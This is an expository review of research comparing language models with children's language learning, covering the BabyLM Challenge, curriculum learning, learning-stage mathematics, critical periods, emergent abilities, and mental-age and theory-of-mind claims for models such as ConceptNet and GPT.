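*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that the first round's winners did better on the competition's tests than Llama 2, a Meta model trained on about two trillion tokens. A good part of what those tests measured therefore didn't require anything close to trillions of words.

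Grammar has been the strongest area. The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, and a model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compared results from several years. The best model, GPT-BERT, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million. Individual people score about 90%. GPT-BERT learns both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden ones. Plain GPT-2 reached only 75% on 100 million words, so design makes a difference.

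The models do much worse on grammar that linguists have long considered hard to learn from examples. To turn "The boy who is smiling is happy" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front, not the first. Children rarely hear sentences that show which rule is right, yet they learn the correct one. Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-2 models trained on fewer than 100 million words scored barely above chance on forming questions. Linguists who follow Noam Chomsky think that children succeed because they are born with constraints on what a grammar can be. Some researchers have cited language models to refute this view, but models that fail with a child's amount of data can't refute it. Their failure doesn't confirm it either, since a different network without such constraints might succeed.

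Knowledge of the world is weaker still. One benchmark asks models to tell plausible situations from implausible ones, where guessing scores 50%. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes a model trained on 10 million words that scored 52.9% on this benchmark, which ranked it sixth of 127 in September 2026.

By 2025 progress on the main track had slowed. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) lists that year's best entries, and no new model trained on 100 million words matched GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner, which the organisers had retrained as a baseline. The best version of GPT-BERT averaged 43.5 across all tests, and the best new model averaged 39.0. Results on the 10-million-word track did improve, from 37.4 to 42.3.

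The competition has tested two common explanations of the data gap: that children can see what people are talking about, and that people respond to them. Neither images nor feedback has made up the difference so far. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that no entry using images beat the baselines. In 2025 entrants could train a model on feedback from a larger one, and none of the results outperformed the models in the main track that had only read text. These are crude substitutes for a parent and a kitchen, so they don't rule the explanations out. (Blind children also become fluent speakers, which suggests that sight isn't the main thing the models are missing.)

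The 2026 round added a track in which a model learns English, Dutch and Chinese from 100 million tokens in total. *Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) describes an entry that was in first place at the time of writing. Edman and Fraser joined short snippets into longer passages, then used an existing language model to shorten the English text, cutting fillers such as "uh" and "you know", and translate it into the other two languages. These steps raised the average score from 39.5 to 48.5, with most of the gain coming from the joining. The entry improved as its text became less like what a child hears, and it relied on a model trained on far more text than any child encounters.

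Similarly, Bazin and colleagues calculate that only about 10% of the training text for GPT-BERT's winning entry was speech to children. Two-thirds came from educational web pages and text written by another model. These models receive about as many words as children do, but resemble them in little else.

### Simple sentences first

If children learn well because they start with simple language, models might benefit from doing the same, which engineers call curriculum learning. In 1993 the psychologist Jeffrey Elman reported that a small network learned an artificial grammar only if it saw simple sentences before complex ones or its memory began small and grew. In 1999 Douglas Rohde and David Plaut repeated the experiment and found that their networks did at least as well when they saw complex sentences from the start.

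BabyLM entrants have often tried sorting training text by sentence length, variety of vocabulary or how deeply clauses nest. Bazin and colleagues conclude that orderings designed by people have produced no consistent improvement. This approach, called curriculum learning, was again the most popular in 2025, but Charpentier and colleagues found that changes to a model's architecture or training objective worked better. Introducing languages one at a time, as a child's family might, did not help in one experiment either. *Language Exposure Matters* (2026) reports that a model trained on 40 million tokens of Dutch, then on an equal mixture of three languages, had a lower average score than a model trained on everything shuffled together.

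Some orderings do help, but they depend on the model's own state. One winner of the 2025 round tracked which words the model predicted poorly and hid those words more often during training. Flashcard programs work in a similar way, but a parent can't measure a toddler's prediction error on every word.

The failure of child-like orderings would tell us more about how children and models differ if we knew that children benefit from them. Frank cites research suggesting that parents don't fine-tune their speech to a child's level, but Bazin and colleagues cite other work in which the grammar children hear becomes more complex as they get older. Either way, the results give little support to the advice that a model should begin with easy material because children do. Mixing simple and advanced material also seems to do no harm, at least for grammar in small models. This weakens one of the explanations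 that Luo, Li and Deng offered for missing core knowledge, that the two kinds of material interfere with each other when a model gets both at once.

### One family at a time

Most of these experiments pool speech from many homes, but a child mainly hears one family. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained models on individual families' speech. They used transcripts from 20 English-speaking families in BabyView, a project in which young children wear head-mounted cameras at home. The transcripts ranged from about a thousand words to 725,000 and totaled 2.8 million.

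Grammar improved with more data even at this scale. On a test similar to BLiMP but with words that children know, GPT-2 models averaged 55% when trained on one family and 67% when trained on all twenty. Scores for world knowledge stayed at chance, 50%, even though Feng and colleagues had removed every test question with a word that wasn't in the transcripts. Families with similar amounts of speech produced models whose scores differed by several points, and the models tended to do better when the speech had more varied and informative sequences of words.

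They also checked whether the words a model did well on were the ones children learned early. The two were somewhat related, but the models' scores predicted when children learned a word no better than a count of how often the word occurred. If the models were learning words the way children do, adding their scores to the count should have improved the prediction.

A second study, *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (October 2026), reports that models trained on speech from one child's surroundings specialise strongly, above all in vocabulary. The specialisation is still detectable in speech from the same home months later. A child who grows up in one household, by comparison, can still talk to strangers. Training on speech from more children, with the same total number of words, made models better at predicting children's language in general but didn't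 clearly improve their grammar.

But the recordings cover only a fraction of what these children heard. At Frank's estimate of 561,000 words a month, the transcripts from all twenty families together amount to about five months of one child's input. So we can't infer from the models' poor results on world knowledge what they would learn from a complete record of a childhood.

Researchers have not settled whether speech to children is good training material. Bazin and colleagues point to GPT-2 models that scored the same on BLiMP whether trained on 4.3 million words of CHILDES or of Wikipedia. *Learning from Child-directed Speech in Two-language Scenarios* (2026) found that models learning a single language made better grammatical judgments when trained on child-directed speech, while models trained on Wikipedia did better on tasks about meaning.

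### Video from a child's head

Transcripts leave out what the child sees. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University trained a model on images as well as words, using 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The model had one network for images and another for words. Training adjusted the two networks to give similar outputs for a video frame and the words spoken at that moment, and different outputs for frames and words from different moments. Given one of 22 common words and four frames from the child's own videos, the model picked the matching frame about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

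This showed that a network with no built-in knowledge of objects or words could learn some word meanings from part of one child's experience. It left open how well the method would work beyond a few common nouns and familiar rooms.

In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of vision-language model, one of them similar in design to Vong's, on far more video: 863 hours from BabyView. They tested the models on nouns, adjectives and eight grammatical constructions, using about 3,700 questions, and both kinds scored near chance. When they trained the same designs on a comparable number of photographs with written captions, the models scored close to CLIP, which was trained on image-text pairs from across the web.

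The captions made the difference because they describe the picture. Lin and colleagues used CLIP to score how well each piece of language matched its own image and how well it matched a random one. On a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means complete separation, the captioned photographs scored 0.92, instructional videos 0.19 and the children's videos 0.01. CLIP may be inaccurate on shaky home video, but a newer model that also handles video ranked the three in the same order. Adults talking to a child evidently spend little time describing what is in front of the camera.

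Children learn from this input anyway. They can follow a speaker's gaze, point at something and wait for its name, or remember at dinner what somebody said about the dog that morning. A training method that pairs each utterance with the video frame at the same instant can do none of this. Lin and colleagues have turned their tests into a public challenge that limits entrants to the BabyView videos, to find out whether a better method could close the gap without better data.

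### What follows from the gap

These results count against the idea that models and children share a learning process. A network that receives roughly a child's amount of language learns much of the grammar, very little about the world, and few word meanings from ordinary household video. It gets no dependable benefit from child-like speech or from receiving its training data in a child-like order. The rival account, that learning depends mostly on the quantity and information content of the text, predicted this pattern better. Evanson and colleagues' finding that models and children learn three grammatical skills in the same order could still be correct, since the same skills may be hard to learn through two different processes.

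It is harder to say how much of the gap comes from the learner and how much from the input. No model has received everything a child gets, including replies from people who care whether the child understands. These experiments also don't match a child's computing power. Choshen and colleagues chose not to limit computation in the competition, partly because a child's brain, by some estimates, does more of it than any entry. A network that did much more computation on each sentence might need fewer sentences.

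The gap does not by itself limit what models can do with more data. The psychologist Steven Pinker and others have cited it in arguments about AI's prospects, but under the scaling law an inefficient learner just needs a larger D. With a β of 0.32, training on a thousand times as much text would leave about 11% of the removable error. Extrapolating from such small models is risky, but developers have in effect tested the prediction by training models on far more text, and the resulting systems can write software and prove theorems.

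Training on more data can also give models abilities that don't appear in experiments with child-sized datasets. A large model can see a made-up word defined once in a prompt and use it correctly in the next sentence, much as an older child might. Charpentier and colleagues cite research in which the internal mechanism for this kind of learning formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, at least sixty times the roughly 40 million words a three-year-old has heard.

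The gap matters more where more data is hard to get. Most of the world's languages have far less written text than English. A model that needed only as much language as a child hears would be very useful for them, but nobody has built one yet.

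## Stages in the training of a neural network

Children need far less language than models do, but the two could still learn in similar stages. The comparison has its best support here. Some networks pass through stages that resemble a child's and even make the same temporary mistakes, and researchers have explained mathematically why the stages occur in a simple case.

### From "went" to "goed" and back

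Many children say "went" at first, then "goed" for a while, then "went" again. Psychologists call this a U-shaped curve because accuracy falls and then recovers. The usual explanation is that the child memorises "went" as a separate word, later notices that English verbs take "-ed" and applies the pattern too widely, and finally learns the exceptions. Children can also give past tenses for made-up verbs, so they aren't only repeating what they have heard.

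In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland built a small network that turned the sounds of a verb into the sounds of its past tense. They gave it no grammatical rules, but it still produced the U-shape seen in children, who say "went", then "goed", then "went" again. This suggested that a child who seems to discover a rule might only be adjusting many connections a little at a time.

Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 that the mind uses a rule for regular verbs and memory for irregular ones. They also attributed the network's U-shape to the order of its training data. Rumelhart and McClelland had started with irregular verbs and then added many regular ones, reasoning that young children know mostly irregular verbs. Pinker and Prince cited evidence that the mix of regular and irregular verbs children hear stays about the same while they are learning.

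The network wasn't very good at the past tense either. *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (Kirov and Cotterell, 2018) reports Pinker and Prince's estimate that it preferred the correct form for only about 67% of verbs. Some of its errors, such as "ated" for "ate" and "pang" for "pinged", are rare in children. The network also stored each word as an unordered set of three-sound sequences, so it couldn't distinguish *algal* ("straight") from *algalgal* ("ramrod straight") in Oykangand, an Australian language.

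Kirov and Cotterell tried again with a modern network that reads and produces sounds one at a time. They used 4,039 English verbs, set some aside for testing and kept the mixture of verbs constant throughout training. The network got 99.8% of its training verbs right and 98.9% of the regular verbs it hadn't seen. When it got an unfamiliar irregular verb wrong, it added "-ed" as children do, as in "throwed". There was no clear overall U-shape, but the network's answers for individual verbs wavered. It gave the past tense of "cling" as "clinged" after five passes through the data, "clung" after eleven and "clinged" again after fourteen, before it settled on "clung". Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman had described similar wavering in children.

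Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (*Are we there yet?*, 2019) checked whether such networks also form the past tense of made-up verbs as people do. Given "scride", an adult might say "scrided", "scrode" or "scrid". They trained 20 copies of the network from different random starting weights. For regular forms, the correlation between a copy's preferences and people's ranged from 0.15 to 0.56. Pooling the answers of 50 copies, as an experimenter would pool the answers of 50 people, still gave a worse match than an older rule-based program.

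Pinker and Prince were right about the 1986 network, but their criticisms don't apply to all networks. A modern network can learn the past tense almost perfectly without built-in rules, though researchers haven't shown that it learns the way a child does. When trained on a realistic mixture of verbs, it reproduced only the small fluctuations in children's learning.

### Broad distinctions before fine ones

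Children generally learn broad categories before narrow ones. For instance, they can tell animals from plants before they can tell birds from fish. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) proves that a very simple network also learns broad categories first.

Their network takes an item, such as a canary, and predicts its properties, such as whether it can fly. It has two layers of weights, which only multiply and add, and all the weights start near zero. The training data can be split mathematically into separate patterns, each linking some items to some properties. If the items are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, one pattern separates animals from plants, another separates the bird from the fish, and another separates the tree from the flower. Each pattern has a strength, *s*, which is larger when the pattern accounts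 for more of the data. The pattern separating animals from plants is the strongest of the three because it involves all four items.

Let *a* be how much of a pattern the network has picked up so far. It starts at a small value, a₀, and rises towards *s* according to

a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

where *t* is time and τ (tau) is a constant that depends on the number of examples and the size of each adjustment. Setting *a* to s/2 and solving for *t* gives the time the network needs to learn half of the pattern:

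t = (τ/2s) ln((s − a₀)/a₀)

If a₀ is 0.01, the network learns half of a pattern of strength 4 in about 0.75τ (ln 399 ≈ 5.99, divided by 8) and half of a pattern of strength 1 in about 2.3τ (ln 99 ≈ 4.60, divided by 2). At 0.75τ, it has learned only about 4% of the weaker pattern. It passes 90% on the stronger pattern before it reaches 10% on the weaker one, so someone watching would see two separate steps.

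The steps occur because the network learns a pattern faster once it has learned part of it. The equation for *a* implies that its growth rate is (2/τ)·a(s − a), which is tiny while *a* is tiny, then large, then small again when little is left to learn. Starting the weights even closer to zero lengthens the delay before *a* rises but not the rise itself, so the step looks more abrupt. The learning rule stays the same throughout, and nothing in the network matures. In a network with only one layer of weights, there are no steps, and both patterns are half learned at about 0.69τ.

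The same mathematics produces temporary mistakes. When the network has separated animals from plants but not yet birds from fish, it represents a salmon and a canary as the same kind of thing. Its prediction that the salmon can fly therefore strengthens for a while, even though no training example supports it. The prediction fades when the network learns to separate birds from fish. Children likewise sometimes believe that worms have bones, although presumably nobody taught them this.

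The network stops predicting that salmon fly with more training alone, which supports the claim that networks outgrow errors. This happens because salmon don't fly in the training data, and the training objective penalises the network for predicting that they do. There is no reason to expect an error to disappear if neither the data nor the objective penalises it. If many web pages repeat a myth, a model may get better at repeating it as it gets better at predicting web pages.

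Some patterns are also too weak for the network to learn at all. Saxe and colleagues consider a category of *K*ₒ items that tend to share *K*f properties, hidden among *N*ₒ items and *N*f properties in total. Whether the network finds the category depends on

C = [(p − q)² / (q(1 − q))] × KₒKf / √(NₒNf)

where *p* is the chance that an item in the category has one of the shared properties and *q* is the chance otherwise. If C is 1 or less, the network never learns the category. With *p* at 60% and *q* at 20%, the first factor is exactly 1. Among 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, a category of 40 items and 40 properties has a C of 1.26, so the network can learn it. A category of 30 items and 30 properties has a C of 0.71, and training for longer on the same data won't help. Doubling the number of items, both inside and outside the category, would raise C to just above 1. "It will improve with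 more training" and "it will improve with more data" are therefore different predictions, and "it will grow out of it" doesn't distinguish them.

These results come from a network far simpler than any language model, although earlier simulations of a more complicated network showed the same progression from broad to fine. Evanson and colleagues found something similar in 48 GPT-2 models, which started with a bias towards plural verbs. The models overcame this bias in simple sentences as training went on, but it lasted to the end in questions and relative clauses.

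### Comparing the order of learning

If the order of learning depends on the data and the objective, models should match children only where those are similar. Chang and Bergen tested this for single words in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021). They trained four networks, including versions of GPT-2 and BERT, on books and Wikipedia articles. They then tracked 611 words from the checklist that parents use to report a child's vocabulary. They counted a word as learned when a model's error on it had fallen halfway from chance to its eventual minimum. For children, they used the age at which half say the word.

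How often a word occurred explained 91–94% of the variation in when the models learned it. In children it explained about 1%. Fyshe (2025), in *Language Learning in LLMs and Babies*, illustrates the difference with some of the first words each learns: "mommy", "hi" and "yum yum" for babies, and "on", "you" and "his" for language models. Chang and Bergen also compared the effects of other features, after allowing for frequency:

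| Feature of the word | Children | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Refers to something concrete | Learned earlier | No clear effect |
| Has more letters | Learned later | Learned earlier |
| Occurs in longer sentences | Learned later | Learned later in three of the four |
| Type of word | Nouns earliest, words like "the" and "of" last | In two of the four, nouns and words like "the" and "of" later than verbs and adjectives |

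Some of this contrast comes from the training text, since books and encyclopedias use words differently from parents. But Feng and colleagues' models, which were trained on families' speech, were also no better than a simple word count at predicting when children learn a word. Chang and Bergen's models also went through stages. Their predictions at first reflected only how common each word was, then loosely reflected which words tend to follow each other, and only later made fuller use of the context.

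Models and children match more closely in grammar, at least for the three skills that Evanson and colleagues compared with children's speech. Their models also learned the 64 language tests in a similar order to one another, with an average correlation of 0.74. However, simple sentences are both more common and less complex than nested ones, and the study couldn't determine which difference explains the order. Either would produce the same order in learners that otherwise have little in common. Evanson and colleagues also cite research by Marvin Lavechin and others in which models trained on recorded speech followed a path similar to children's in learning about sounds and words.

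Shah, Bhardwaj and Varma (2024), in *Development of Cognitive Intelligence in Pre-trained Language Models*, looked at a wider range of abilities. They used Pythia, a family of eight language models whose developers saved 154 copies of each during training. The tests covered numerical ability, grammar, how typical an item is of its category (a pigeon is a more typical bird than an ostrich), and Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the solver completes a grid of shapes. Because the models read only text, the puzzles used numbers to represent the shapes.

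Grammar improved mainly between 250 million and 7 billion tokens of training, and performance on the puzzles between 1 billion and 20 billion. Children also develop language before this kind of reasoning. Shah and colleagues call the match weak, and the two periods overlap. With only two abilities, a random order would match the children's half the time. All eight models also received their text in the same order, which could have produced the pattern, though Shah and colleagues think this unlikely.

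The later stages of training are more informative. Scores on grammar and the puzzles kept rising, but measures of how closely the models' handling of numbers and categories resembled people's became unstable. Shah and colleagues conclude that, after a certain point, training reduces the models' prediction error without making them more like people. We should expect this, because the training objective rewards accurate prediction, and resemblance to people matters only when it improves prediction.

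Training on more child-like text doesn't guarantee a complete match with child development either. Shah's *Teaching Language Models to Grow Up* reports that smaller models trained on child-directed text reach many milestones but still mishandle sentences whose meaning depends on how the parts combine. Other researchers have since tracked models' performance on false-belief tasks during training.

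The order in which language models learn language resembles children's mostly at a coarse level. Both learn simple sentences before nested ones, but they differ in which words they learn first. The resemblance is weak evidence for a shared learning process, and it is of limited use for forecasting. If a model handles relative clauses, we still don't know which of a four-year-old's other abilities it has.

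### Critical periods

Some changes in children seem to depend on age itself. People who start a second language after early childhood usually find it harder to master. People who stop hearing their first language as adults also keep it better than those who stop as children. A study of Korean-born adoptees in France found that they no longer recognised Korean, although some had lived in Korea for up to eight years. Psychologists disagree about whether such critical periods come from maturation, for example when the brain removes unused connections, or from learning itself, as experience with one language makes the connections harder to change.

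If learning alone were enough to produce critical period effects, language models should show them too. In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) trained models on pairs of languages. Some models received both languages from the start, and others received the second only after they had finished learning the first. The researchers kept the amount of text in each language the same.

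The models differed from people in both respects. Starting the second language late did no harm and sometimes helped. But models that were no longer trained on their first language forgot it, even after extensive training on it. Engineers know well that earlier learning often helps a network learn something related, and that training on new material can erase what it learned before.

Constantinescu and colleagues then penalized changes to the weights during training on the second language, most heavily for the weights that mattered most to the first. The models had more difficulty learning the second language and retained the first, as people do. So reduced flexibility can produce both effects at once, but these models showed them together only after a deliberate change to the training.

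This is evidence against the idea that any successful language learner must have a critical period. As Constantinescu and colleagues acknowledge, it is only weak evidence that maturation causes the critical period in people, because people and models differ in many other ways. It also doesn't rule out lasting effects of early training on networks. In 2019 Alessandro Achille and colleagues reported that image-recognition networks trained too long on blurred pictures at the start never fully recovered after switching to sharp ones.

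### Are sudden new abilities real?

People often picture children reaching a new stage quickly, unable to do something one month and able to do it the next. Large language models have seemed to behave similarly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that it couldn't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They catalogued 137 examples. Typically, scores stay near chance as models get larger, then rise sharply. If this happens often, tests of today's models may give little warning of what the next ones can do.

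Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring produces most of these jumps. Suppose the chance that a model gets a single token right is

p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

where N is the number of weights, and *c* and α (alpha) are constants, with α below zero. As N grows, *p* rises smoothly towards 1. But if a test counts an answer only when all L of its tokens are right, the score is roughly p^L. For a five-digit sum with one token per digit, raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.7 lifts the score from 3% to 17%, and raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 lifts it to 59%. Meanwhile, the average number of wrong digits, 5(1 − p), falls steadily from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

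Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model with a *p* of 0.25 would get about one in a thousand five-digit sums right, so it would probably score zero on a 100-question test.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this explanation in several ways. When they rescored GPT-3 models' answers to arithmetic problems by how many digits were wrong, the jump became a gradual improvement. When they asked many more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. They also produced apparent jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

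The choice of score matters for children too. An experimenter who records only whether a child passes a test will see a sudden change even if the child improved gradually. Frank's estimate of how fast children's word learning accelerates has a similar problem.

Thresholds in ability can be real, not just a result of how a task is scored. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval task that a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, can't solve without a minimum number of layers. More lenient scoring wouldn't enable a network with fewer layers to solve it. But anyone who knows the minimum can predict this threshold, so it isn't an example of an unpredictable jump.

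The training of ordinary language models provides a stronger example. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a 2022 study in which Catherine Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models during training. Every model with more than one layer changed abruptly when it formed an induction head, the mechanism Charpentier and colleagues mention for learning from a prompt. One part of it records which token came before each token in the passage. Another part uses this record to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the same token will follow it again. After an unusual surname appears once in a story, the model can complete it from its first syllable the next time.

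Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicted tokens late in a passage than tokens near the start. The advantage was less than 0.15 in units of −log *p* before the change and about 0.4 afterwards. At 0.4, the model gave the correct token roughly 1.5 times as much probability late in a passage as it did early on. This measure gives partial credit for every token, so Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation doesn't apply. But the change occurred during training, while the original dispute was about differences between small and large models.

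*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reviews evidence that when researchers train the same model several times from different random starting weights, some copies may acquire an ability while others don't, with few in between. More copies succeed as models get larger, so the average rises smoothly, and a graph of it can hide real jumps in individual copies. Harsh scoring can have the opposite effect, making gradual improvement look like a jump.

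Berti and colleagues also discuss a stricter standard from David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, which requires more than a steep graph. There must be evidence that the network has reorganised itself internally in a way that explains the new behaviour. Induction heads are a good candidate for meeting this standard, but nobody has tested most of the 137 catalogued abilities against it. In October 2026 *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the suddenness of new abilities as contested.

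The cause of a jump matters a great deal for forecasting. If a jump comes from the scoring, we can often predict it by measuring *p* in smaller models and calculating p^L. The practical effect can still be abrupt, since an accountant needs every digit of a sum to be right. If a jump comes from a new internal mechanism, the abilities that depend on that mechanism may improve together, which is the closest thing in these studies to one of Piaget's stages. Researchers would have to examine the network to identify those abilities, because they can't infer them from the ages at which children develop theirs.

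## Giving a language model a mental age

Even if models don't acquire abilities in the order children do, a finished model could still match a child of some age overall. In 2013, researchers at the University of Illinois at Chicago made such a claim in the title of a paper, "Verbal IQ of a Four-Year Old Achieved by an AI System". The system was ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts, such as that a fawn is a deer, collected largely from volunteers on the web. Unlike most such claims, this one came with a calculation, so we can check what the age meant.

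### How a score becomes an age

Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon introduced mental ages in Paris in 1908, as part of their work on identifying pupils who needed extra help. Testers give many children the same questions and work out the average score at each age. A person's mental age is the age at which the average score equals their own. If five-year-olds average 20 points and six-year-olds average 26, a child with 23 points has a mental age of about five and a half.

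Modern IQ tests instead compare children with others of the same age. IQ is 100 + 15z, where z is how many standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary) the child's score is above or below the average for that age. A child who scores as well as the average four-year-old would have an IQ of 100 at age four and a lower IQ at age five.

A single number is useful because children's abilities rise together. A typical seven-year-old does better than a typical five-year-old at vocabulary, arithmetic and memory. Among children of the same age, those who do well at one also tend to do well at the others, a pattern that Charles Spearman described in 1904. A psychologist can therefore learn something from a few dozen questions about many abilities that the test doesn't cover.

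Machines don't have to follow this pattern. A pocket calculator would outscore most adults on an arithmetic test and score zero on a vocabulary test, so the average of the two scores wouldn't describe its abilities.

### ConceptNet at four

The same researchers, Ohlsson, Sloan and colleagues, published their full results in *Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System's Performance on a Verbal IQ Test* (2015). They gave ConceptNet the verbal part of a standard IQ test for children aged four to seven, and wrote a short program to turn the questions into database queries. The test's tables give an IQ only for a stated age, and ConceptNet has no age, so they tried several. Its verbal IQ was 100 if they treated it as a four-year-old, 88 as a five-year-old and 72 as a seven-year-old.

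The 100 was an average of very different results. On each subtest, four-year-olds average 10 with a standard deviation of 3.

| Subtest | What the child has to do | ConceptNet's score as a four-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Say what a word means | 13 |
| Similarities | Say what two things have in common | 13 |
| Information | Answer factual questions about everyday things | 10 |
| Word Reasoning | Name something from clues | 7 |
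| Comprehension | Explain, for example, why people shake hands | 7 |

About 84% of four-year-olds score below 13, and about 16% score below 7. The examiner calculates verbal IQ from three of the five subtests and has some choice of which three. With the standard three, ConceptNet scored at the 50th percentile for its supposed age. With other permitted choices, it scored at the 21st or the 79th.

The result was also unstable. A minor update that added about 5% more concepts to the database lowered ConceptNet's score on Similarities from 19 to 13, a drop of two standard deviations. Learning a few more facts would not lower a child's score that much.

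ConceptNet's mistakes were not much like a child's either. The real test questions are confidential, so Ohlsson and colleagues reported answers to similar ones they had made up. When asked where food goes when you swallow it, the system answered "refrigerator". After three clues describing a lion, ending with one that called it a big yellowish-brown cat, its best guess was a dog and its second was a farm. The researchers warned that their results did not show that ConceptNet had the verbal abilities of a four-year-old. They recommended using children's IQ tests to compare AI systems and find their weak points, which the subtest scores do well.

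### Ages for GPT

Ten years later, Michal Kosinski of Stanford University compared language models with children on a single ability, understanding that other people can hold false beliefs. In one story, a bag is full of popcorn but its label says "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it, reads the label. The model then completes one sentence about what is in the bag and another about what Sam believes is in it. The right answers are popcorn and chocolate. Most three-year-olds given a task like this say Sam will expect popcorn, because they know it's there.

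In another kind of story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. The model has to predict that John will look in the basket. Research assistants wrote 20 new stories of each kind so that models couldn't repeat answers from their training text.

Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, reported that the best model, davinci-003, performed like a nine-year-old. Davinci-003 was a version of GPT-3.5, the family of models behind the first ChatGPT. After Kosinski revised the paper in March, Discover Magazine's *Have AI Language Models Achieved Theory of Mind?* put GPT-3.5's age at seven. The ages had changed again by the time a journal published the work in 2024 as *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*.

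| Model | February 2023 | March 2023 | Published version, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci-001 (2020) | About 30%, below age 5 | About 40%, age 3½ | None solved |
| davinci-002 (January 2022) | 70%, age 7 | 70%, age 6 | 5%, below age 3 |
| davinci-003 (November 2022) | 93%, age 9 | About 90%, age 7 | 20%, below age 3 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Not tested | 95% | 75%, age 6 |

Between February and March, davinci-002's score stayed at 70% but its estimated mental age fell by a year, presumably because Kosinski compared the score with different studies of children. The estimate for davinci-003 fell from nine years to less than three, although the model was the same.

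Most of that fall came from better testing. When Kosinski revised the stories on reviewers' advice, davinci-003's score dropped from 90% to 60%. He then added control stories in which the character isn't mistaken, for example because Sam opens the bag and looks inside. A model that always answers as if the character is mistaken will pass the original stories and fail the controls. With the controls included, davinci-003 solved only 20% of the tasks.

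But the stricter scoring also made the comparison with children less fair. A model had to answer 16 prompts correctly to solve one task, whereas the children in the comparison studies did not have to give 16 correct answers to earn one point. If a model answered each prompt correctly with probability p, independently of the others, it would solve p¹⁶ of the tasks. A score of 20% would then mean it answered about 90% of prompts correctly, and a score of 75% would mean about 98%. A model that answers nine prompts in ten correctly doesn't seem comparable to a child under three. These figures are only a rough guide, because the model's actual mistakes were probably concentrated in the controls.

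Children might also do worse if they had to pass the controls. In 2010 William Fabricius and colleagues reported that many four- to six-year-olds who pass false-belief tasks fail similar tasks in which the character's belief is true. So we can't take a mental age of "below three" or "six" any more literally than one of "nine".

Even in the published version, GPT-4 solved 90% of the tasks about labelled containers and only 60% of those about moved objects. Kosinski argues that both kinds of task depend on a single ability, because scores on the two correlated at 0.98 across the 11 models. But most of those models solved few or no tasks of either kind, which would produce a high correlation even if the tasks depended on different abilities.

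### The transparent bag

*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) tested whether davinci-003 could handle small changes to two of the stories. If the model understood beliefs as well as a nine-year-old, it should have coped easily, but it failed all eight variations. When the bag was transparent, the model still gave a 95% probability that Sam would believe the bag held chocolate. It gave 98% when Sam couldn't read, 97% when a friend had told her to ignore the label and she believed the friend, and 87% when Sam had filled the bag with popcorn and written the label herself. In the cat story, the model predicted that even Mark, who had moved the cat, would think it was still in the basket.

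Some answers depended on details that had nothing to do with beliefs. When Ullman tested the model indirectly on the transparent bag, by asking what Sam loves eating, it correctly favoured popcorn, but an accidental double space in the prompt changed its answer to chocolate.

Ullman thinks failures like these should count for more than the average score. If a machine answers a hundred questions like 5 × 5 correctly but can't do 213 × 261, the failure suggests that it has memorised answers, not that it is 99% of the way to knowing how to multiply. Kosinski replied that a few failures on two of the 40 stories aren't enough to show how often a model fails, and that a model might get the transparent bag wrong because it doesn't understand transparency.

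Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tested that explanation by adding one missing step of the reasoning at a time. GPT-4 got about 20% of the transparent-container stories right, where guessing between the two foods would give 50%. Adding that anyone could see inside made no difference. Adding that the character looked at the container raised the score to 40%, and adding that she also recognised what was inside raised it to 90%. The improvement didn't come only from mentioning a mental state or putting more words between the label and the question, since the score was 56% when the character "visualizes" the contents and 27% when she recognised what the label said.

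GPT-4 could work out what someone would believe from what they had recognised, but it often failed to infer that a person who looks at a clear container of ice cream recognises ice cream, which a six-year-old would hardly need to be told. This counts against both the idea that GPT-4 had only memorised the classic stories and the practice of giving it the mental age of a child who passes them. GPT-3.5 scored only 54% even with the full explanation, so it probably had other problems.

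GPT-4 is now an old model, and there don't seem to be published results on these altered stories for the leading models of 2026. Those models would probably get the transparent-bag story right, since they can reason at length before answering. But Ullman's examples have been online since 2023 and may be in their training data, so a correct answer today would be weaker evidence of understanding than one in 2023.

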